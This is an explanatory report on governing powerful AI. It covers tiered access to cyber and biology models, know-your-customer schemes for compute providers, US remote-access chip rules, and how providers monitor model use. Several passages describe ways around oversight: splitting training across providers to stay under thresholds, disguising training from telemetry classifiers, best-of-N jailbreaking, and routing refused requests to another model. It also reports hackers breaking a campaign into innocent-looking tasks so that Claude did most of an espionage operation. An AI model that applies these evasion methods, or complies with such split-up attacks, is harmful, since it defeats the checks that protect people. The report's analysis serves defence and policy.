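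A more capable life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own admission process. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI offered to sponsor access for outside developers of tools against pandemics and opened the model to selected American and allied government bodies. Customers admitted to Anthropic's cyber tiers are still subject to the same biology filters.

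### Who chooses the trusted customers

Developers mostly decide who gets access, but the US government has a growing say. Besides its part in Anthropic's top tier, it can help select the first users of new models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary of a June 2026 order, describes a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government a strong model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

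Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS that giving the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". His worry seems reasonable, because an applicant can't easily show that officials misapplied criteria it has never seen.

### The argument for tiered access

OpenAI argues that the risk of a cyber-capable model depends on the user as well as on the model, so a developer should give more ability to people it has more reason to trust. The argument needs three premises:

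1. The developer can identify dangerous uses.
2. It can recognise the people who have a legitimate need for them.
3. Those people will stay honest after it admits them.

If all three hold, tiers are better than giving everyone the full model or giving it to nobody. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that participants in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. If Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, defenders would have had to find those flaws some other way.

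### Can a developer identify dangerous uses?

Security testers and thieves can use the same code. In June 2026, Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos widely, and that it knew of no other developer that did. About a week later it released Fable 5, a public version with deliberately cautious filters. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests to an older model, and that Anthropic expected this to affect some legitimate security work.

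Defenders of tiers can reply that the filters can be imprecise as long as they catch everything dangerous, because honest professionals whom they block can apply for an exemption. This works only for those who get the exemption, and it still assumes that the filters detect dangerous requests. They did so in all 50 of Anthropic's test runs, but those were openly cyber operations, whereas the Chinese hackers of 2025 had split theirs into innocent-looking pieces.

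### Can it recognise legitimate users?

The checks favour people with documents. A self-taught researcher may be as good as a certified tester at a large firm, but individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier. Organisations that apply must confirm that they do background checks on staff, control staff devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. These precautions are sensible, but they're expensive for a three-person firm.

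The contract also requires businesses in OpenAI's cyber programme to cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on a customer's liability. A large bank can bear that risk more easily than a small testing firm.

Some applicants in poorer countries may also lack a document that the checks accept, or the money for certificates and audits. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the access or force an organisation to share it. A hospital's security team might therefore fail the checks because of its country's government, even though the hospital needs protection as much as any other. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over fifteen countries.

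Anthropic's lowest tier partly addresses these complaints. It is open to individuals, has a two-day target and covers most defensive work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described another approach, giving people the model's results without access to the model itself. Corporate customers can have Mythos scan their own code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. That may be enough for a hospital that wants its software repaired, but a researcher investigating a new kind of attack needs more. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software.

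Sharing results doesn't answer the objection that tiers favour established companies, and may strengthen it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios, which argued that the developers now help decide who can compete in cybersecurity. If hospitals receive Mythos's repairs through the products of Anthropic's partners, the partners gain customers. A start-up with a better idea for such a product must first get Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also sells its own security product, so it decides on applications from some of its competitors.

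OpenAI's response to charges of favouritism is to use objective criteria and gradually automate the decisions. It says it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automation makes lobbying harder, but it can leave nobody able to correct a mistake. According to OpenAI's verification page, staff can't override a result or give further details about it.

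A security researcher wrote in the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Anthropic had verified them instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing them although their ID had passed. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Another customer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that they had been refused without a reason or a second try. Two posts can't show how common such refusals are, but a developer that gives no reasons makes it hard to find out. Anthropic lets people contact it when verification fails and appeal bans.

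Vetting also reduces customers' privacy, even if they pass. When Anthropic began checking IDs in April 2026, some users worried about who would store their data and for what purpose, according to TechRadar. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data or copy the images. The images stay with Persona, the verification company that OpenAI also uses, though Anthropic can view them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This should reassure people who fear advertisers, but it is less reassuring for someone who investigates a government's spyware, because Anthropic will hand over verification data in response to a valid legal demand.

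### Do admitted users stay honest?

Vetting assesses a customer at one moment. Afterwards, an employee may turn to crime, a new owner may have different aims, or a thief may steal the account. Tiered access makes theft more tempting, because a verified account lets its user do things that an ordinary one doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

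The developers respond by limiting what one bad user can do. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and admits only members of the team named in the application. It forbids some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, in every tier. Requiring hardware keys and short-lived passwords makes theft harder. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because such organisations may pass on the model's abilities.

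These measures do less to stop an organisation whose own directors break the rules. To deal with such organisations, Anthropic relies on records of how members use the models, and it normally requires members to accept this record-keeping when they join. But it lets organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models use the programme internally with no data retained. These organisations already have looser filters because of their tier, and Anthropic has no stored prompts to examine if it later suspects that it should not have admitted one of them.

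## Renting computing power: knowing who the customer is and what it runs

A customer that fails Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks can instead rent bare computers from an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider. It might run an open-weight model on them or, if it can afford thousands of chips, train its own. The provider doesn't read prompts or apply filters, so it has to judge the customer by its account and its use of the machines.

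### What the provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six computing providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers. They classified the information that providers have, or could have, about a customer.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, bank card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
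| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| The whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | Partly, at the same price |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings of the model | No | No need to |

Providers deliberately avoid looking at what customers run, since few companies would develop a valuable model on machines whose owner could copy it. Some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. A privacy promise also limited what Microsoft could see of its Azure customers.

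A provider learns most about its largest customers. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips, connected by a fast network, for weeks or months, and few other jobs do. An advertising agency that sorts 50,000 posts for a ministry might need only one machine for an afternoon, so its bill would be similar to a student's.

### Vetting by the amount of computing

The idea of vetting only the largest customers comes from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The United States had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, but they could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to vet any customer whose total use of computing power reaches a set amount. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4,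 which would have covered a handful of models at the time.

A customer approaching the threshold would have to name its directors and owners, explain what it wants the computing power for and identify anyone it sublets the machines to. The provider would then watch for use that doesn't fit the explanation, such as signs that a customer is training a model after saying it would only run a finished one. The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern and a request for far more computing power than today's best models need.

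Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting computing power to Chinese customers. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control its use, but a provider can shut off a rented chip at any moment. They therefore wanted the government to restrict only the rentals that worried it.

Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal into four roles for a computing provider:

- As a securer, it protects models and data from theft.
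- As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much.
- As a verifier, it checks that information against what customers have declared.
- As an enforcer, it limits or ends access.

Providers already do much of the first two for business reasons. They can easily enforce rules against an account, but enforcing a ban on a particular model is hard because they would need to inspect each customer's computing work to know which model the customer was running.

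### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A US executive order issued in October 2023 required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's AI law SB 53 uses the same threshold. Computing providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour), so they can estimate when a customer reaches it.

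Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. Then:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 6,900 hours, or 289 days

The provider knows how many chip-hours the customer has used, but not that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. A cautious provider would therefore start asking questions at 28 million chip-hours, which would be enough for 10^26 operations at top speed. By then the customer would probably have performed only about 4 × 10^25.

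The total is also only an upper limit on the size of any one job. The customer may have trained twenty small models, or none. A company with a popular chatbot could pass 10^26 just by answering its users' questions.

A customer that wants to avoid attention can divide the work. Here is the same job with one provider and with five:

| | One provider | Each of five providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 2,000 |
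| Duration | 289 days | 289 days |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 14 million |
| Operations | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 20% |

None of the five companies has a customer near the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version of the scheme with early warnings at set fractions of the threshold. In this example, a warning at half the threshold would never go off. A warning at a tenth would go off at all five companies after about 145 days, but also for every honest customer of that size.

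Splitting a training job between providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting is much more feasible than before, but that it is unclear how likely anyone is to try it. A provider might notice regular traffic to machines elsewhere, but it would need the other providers' records to tell whether the traffic was part of a split training job.

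Banks have had this problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoided the reports by splitting large transactions into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that later became a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that computing providers share information to catch customers who split their computing use in the same way, but they warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. A government office could avoid that difficulty by collecting the totals and adding them up itself, provided it had authority over all five companies.

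### Capable models below the threshold

A developer may not need to split anything. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of those models had advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models.

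Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks it trains more efficiently.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would reduce it to 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The customer with five providers would pass it with each one halfway through the job, and would need at least ten providers to stay within it. But providers would have to vet many more customers, most of them harmless.

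In a forum post on *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One commenter points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models having used more.

The worry is reasonable, and Egan and Heim had already written that more efficient training might require a lower threshold. But Anthropic's methods are not available to everyone, and a less skilled developer would need more computing power to reach the same result. A threshold may therefore still apply to imitators for some time after the leaders can stay below it.

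### Recognising training without reading the code

A provider cannot tell a training run from a busy chatbot by chip-hours alone, so researchers have looked for other signs. When a model answers a question, the chips pass the text through it once. In training, they must also work backwards to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

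Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and how busy the chip is. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished ones, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training a model, without access to the customer's code or data.

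The researchers also ran five rounds in which they disguised training jobs and then improved the classifier. The classifier stayed very accurate when the training ran on several chips at once, as any large job would. It did worse on some disguised jobs on a single chip, especially when the person hiding them knew how the classifier worked.

When few customers break the rules, even a small error rate can mean that most alarms are false. If ten of 1,000 large jobs are undeclared training, the classifier would probably find all ten, but at the study's false-alarm rate of about 3% it would also flag about 30 of the other 990. About three quarters of the flagged jobs would then be false alarms. Watching each job for longer might reduce the errors, but a provider should still respond to an alarm by asking the customer about the job, not by switching off its machines. Heim and colleagues similarly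 doubted that a 5% error rate would be acceptable if an alarm meant a report to a regulator.

Another approach is to measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million measurements a second. A classifier using these measurements distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Software on the machine cannot falsify the probe's readings. This is most useful to a government inspector who doesn't trust the data centre, but it could also help a provider whose customer controls the machine's operating system.

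However, other work can look like training in power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of activity that involved no training, including a finished model answering requests at regular intervals. Every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. A detection therefore shows that the chips are working in the rhythm of training, but they may be doing something else.

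A provider could also ask customers what they are running and check whether the answer is true. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) develops detectors that check such declarations against the electric current a chip draws. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses confidential computing, which could let a customer prove a particular fact about its job while keeping the code secret.

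These methods reveal the kind of work and sometimes its size, but not its purpose. Training a model to read X-rays may use power in much the same way as training one to write malware.

### American rules on renting chips

The United States has approached rented computing through two separate bodies of law, one of which concerns the identity of cloud customers. In January 2021 an executive order told the Commerce Department to require American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies to identify their foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would also require companies to report foreign customers that train highly capable AI models. It apparently has not finalized the rule.

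The other is export control, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented it.

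The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued guidance asking chip sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. It also warned that renting chips to Chinese customers to train military or intelligence models could require a licence.

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit power to license remote access and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the Senate passes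 it first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

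"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this at 758 H100 chips or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. The limit depends on the number of chips, not how long they run. At the speed assumed above, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and a little over a year to perform 10^25. The new rule is therefore much stricter for Chinese customers abroad than the old reporting threshold.

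Splitting a job across a provider's own sites won't necessarily avoid the limit either, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work through a network, even if they are far apart. It is less clear whether this covers five unrelated companies that serve the same customer.

The rule works mainly through the companies that sell chips. A seller has to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre also needs a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting above the limit to Chinese companies. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

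There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose products or videos for users of shops and social media, but it may be hard to police. Companies also train recommender systems, so a data centre with a classifier that detects training still could not tell whether a customer was improving a video feed or building a chatbot, and would probably have to rely on the customer's word.

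The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent a thousand H100s in Virginia, although the same rental in Malaysia would exceed the limit. Under the identity rule proposed in 2024, the government would at least learn about large training jobs that Chinese companies run in the United States.

Lawyers doubt whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

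Neither the European Union's AI Act nor China's real-name registration rules make a data centre responsible for checking what its largest customers train. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer, not the computing provider, must notify the European Commission. China requires real-name registration for many online services, which establishes who the customer is but doesn't limit computing.

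### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the service through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. American rules prevented it from buying either chip.

At $4 per chip-hour, the purchase would have paid for 7,000 chip-hours, a ten-thousandth of what the 10^26 training job needs. It seems to have been lawful, because no chip went to China and BIS did not then treat computing capacity as an export. Nothing in the report showed that the university had broken Amazon's terms, although Amazon may have known less about the university than about the intermediary.

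Later cases involved far more computing. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly rented servers in Indonesia containing about 2,300 Nvidia chips. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

| Customer | Reported rental | Does the November 2026 rule cover it? |
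|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | A small Amazon account | Too small to reach the limit by itself |
| ByteDance | Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle | Not if the chips are in the United States |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 chips in Indonesia | Yes, at nearly seven times the limit |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Data centres in Southeast Asia, allegedly to train language models | Yes, if above the limit |
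| Moonshot | Nvidia chips in East Asia, according to the US government | Yes, if above the limit |

The Oracle rental appears in ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, and the allegation against Moonshot in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

BIS now says that some of these rentals were illegal all along. It reads the 2023 rule as already covering chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main user of the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". INF Tech's case fits BIS's reading better than most, because the operator bought the chips with INF Tech in mind. But companies that followed BIS's published advice have a strong argument that they could not have known.

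Violating export law is also different from breaching the provider's terms. The Indonesian operator evidently knew who its customer was and wanted the business, so INF Tech did not need to deceive it. The operator would have learned nothing new from better customer checks. Such checks help only if the provider has a reason to refuse the customer, and the November rule creates one by putting the operator's future supply of chips at risk.

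Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit, telling buyers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia cannot take back chips it has sold, so its only sanction is to refuse the next order. Its limit is also looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers without breaking Nvidia's rule, but this would exceed the government's limit more than six times over.

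### Confidentiality, moving abroad and cost

Customers fear that monitoring will expose their trade secrets. Egan and Heim reply that providers already know the chip-hours and the type of cluster, because customers order and pay for them. That is a good answer when providers only measure how much computing a customer uses, but a weaker one when they try to classify what the customer runs. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings from single machines could reveal details of a customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which other researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

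Readings taken once a second presumably reveal less about a customer's work than readings taken ten million times a second. Providers could therefore take the once-a-second readings for every customer above the threshold, and the more frequent ones only when a customer's explanation doesn't match its use.

The second objection is that strict providers will lose customers to lax ones abroad. Heim and colleagues accept this and think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The November rule partly avoids the problem by applying to American chips wherever they go, and BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

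It can't do much about data centres that use Chinese chips. Telepolis describes these chips as slower and more power-hungry than Western ones, which is a drawback for customers who switch, but Egan and Heim worried that a blanket ban would push China to concentrate on its own chips. An American provider that turns away a Chinese customer also can't watch that customer or cut it off later. Refusal makes sense for a customer that the government would never want served, but refusing a university with a $28,000 account probably loses more in information than it gains in security.

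The third concern is cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with rules against financial crime cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, but they expect a computing scheme to be much less burdensome because it would affect only a few large customers. They are surely right at a threshold of 10^26. The job in the example costs about $280 million at $4 per chip-hour, and thoroughly investigating the customer's owners would add almost nothing to that.

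The argument is less convincing for the November rule, whose limit is equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100s each. A small data centre in Thailand may have little more than that. To reassure its chip supplier, it must find out who ultimately owns its customers and keep records to prove it. Even if it turns away Chinese companies, it still has to establish which of its other customers have Chinese owners. The cheapest solution may be to refuse anyone with a complicated ownership structure, which would leave some legitimate foreign start-ups with fewer places to rent computing power.

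## Monitoring how customers use a model

A company that hosts an AI model can read its customers' requests, which a company that only rents out computers ordinarily can't. There are far too many requests for staff to read them all, so software examines them and passes a small share to staff. Unlike vetting, this monitoring can continue for as long as the customer uses the model.

### From a request to a human reviewer

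The advertising agency makes 2,000 requests to sort posts for the ministry. A classifier, which here separates harmful text from harmless, first checks each one. It may check the request, the answer or both. Checking both helps because a list of quantities and temperatures is hard to interpret without the question that prompted it.

Examining every exchange thoroughly would take a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that cut the computing needed for screening by a factor of more than 40. A quick check covers every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower check. The quick check uses probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and none found a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick that would reliably get detailed answers to all the test questions about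 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI also uses reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When its tools find a problem in ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and bans people only for egregious behaviour.

Each of the agency's requests would probably pass all of these filters, but the company can also score the account over time. Suppose a filter raises a mild warning on one in 200 requests from market researchers and one in 20 from people profiling voters. A single warning would still probably come from a market researcher, since they are far more common. Over 2,000 requests, however, a market researcher would collect about 10 warnings and the agency about 100, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

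A company can act on such a record without closing the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview doesn't explain how OpenAI picks these users.

Before deciding what to do about the agency, the provider needs to find out what it was doing, ideally without having someone read all 2,000 requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method Anthropic uses to monitor models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. For the agency, the first summary might be "sorted 25 posts by town and political leaning", and the final one "sorted 50,000 people by political leaning in three days".

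Summaries can also protect privacy by describing the pattern without naming the customer or the people who wrote the posts. But a summary may omit details that would clear the customer, so a reviewer considering a ban should still read the original text. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research with room to improve.

Human review is the last stage of monitoring. OpenAI's reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss a user's intent. Some investigations start with outside information, such as the leads Anthropic gets from intelligence partners and public sources, or the reports OpenAI accepts from users.

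### What the companies keep and who can read it

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's strongest models, by default | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automatic flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
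| OpenAI's API, by default | In OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff may review flagged content |
| OpenAI's Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | No human reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags the content | OpenAI's staff |

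Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that every time a reviewer opens a customer's data, a log that reviewers can't alter records it. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties. If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to consumers' chats.

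OpenAI's Private Safety Processing tries to find patterns without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026), automated systems compare related interactions in the customer's storage. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can decide whether to act, and the customer can share more information if it wants to appeal.

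Unlike a warning that goes only to the customer, this signal would reach OpenAI even if the agency's directors had ordered the misuse. The scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

"Zero" retention has exceptions. If a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for human review regardless of the customer's contract. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The customer would then have to accept Safety Retention for those models or stop using them.

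### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

- True alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

A malicious account is 990 times as likely as an honest one to set off the monitor (0.99 ÷ 0.001). But before an alarm, the odds that any given account is malicious are about 1 to 100,000, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 100.

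Now the company runs a second check on the flagged accounts. The check confirms 95% of the malicious ones and, if its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones. About half of the remaining alarms are then correct. If the check tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor and wrongly confirms half of the honest accounts, it hardly helps.

| | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Alarms that are right |
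|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| With an independent second check | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| With a second check that repeats the first one's mistakes | 94 | 5,000 | 2% |

Human reviewers who spend ten minutes on each account would need nearly 1,700 hours to go through all the first monitor's alarms, but only 32 hours for those left after the independent check. But the check also makes the company miss six malicious accounts instead of one.

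To be independent, a second check needs to look at different evidence. Another classifier that reads the same sentence will probably make the same mistakes. Anthropic reports that its classifier for nuclear weapons wrongly flagged some conversations when events in the Middle East led many people to discuss such weapons. It says hierarchical summarisation, which considered several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as talk about the news.

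When only 1% of alarms are correct, an alarm justifies another automatic check but is a poor reason to ban anyone. Even after the second check, banning every account still flagged would shut out slightly more honest customers than malicious ones.

In practice, a provider doesn't know how many of its accounts are malicious. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these don't include any malicious accounts it missed. A provider can write its own test cases and measure how many its monitor catches, but real attackers may behave differently.

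### Campaigns that the companies detected

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had posed as security testers, and disclosed the case that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers had built a program around Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The program gave many copies of Claude separate tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password.

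Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it took one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and explore the system behind it. The human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

Each of the hackers' tasks looked legitimate by itself, but the volume was suspicious. At the peak they made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no human could manage. This activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations.

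The hackers broke into a handful of their roughly 30 targets, so the monitoring evidently came too late to prevent all the damage. Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers down. They had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

OpenAI's threat report of February 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers scams and covert influence campaigns, including a Chinese campaign that its operators called "Cyber Special Operations". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts on X from one case, each from a different account. Their text matched a batch of comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated. X could see the posts, but OpenAI's records were needed to connect them to one author.

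A company that investigates break-ins can also find evidence of AI misuse, even when the attacker used a competitor's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, combines information from Gemini, Google's model, with investigations by Mandiant, its business that helps organisations after break-ins. Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (code that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed had been developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented this.

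These reports cover only misuse that the companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical, because it selected the most notable and novel ones. They include some failures, such as a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Cases that Anthropic never discovered could look quite different, particularly if their operators were more careful.

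### What monitoring misses

A company that keeps no records can screen each exchange but can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the company kept records, it could see that it had refused hundreds of nearly identical requests.

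Some customers seek out zero retention for this reason. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' requests, and its developer built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

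Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research could help produce vaccines. A filter that acts on individual requests exposed the platform, so Anthropic might not have noticed the scientists if they had asked only for things the filter allowed.

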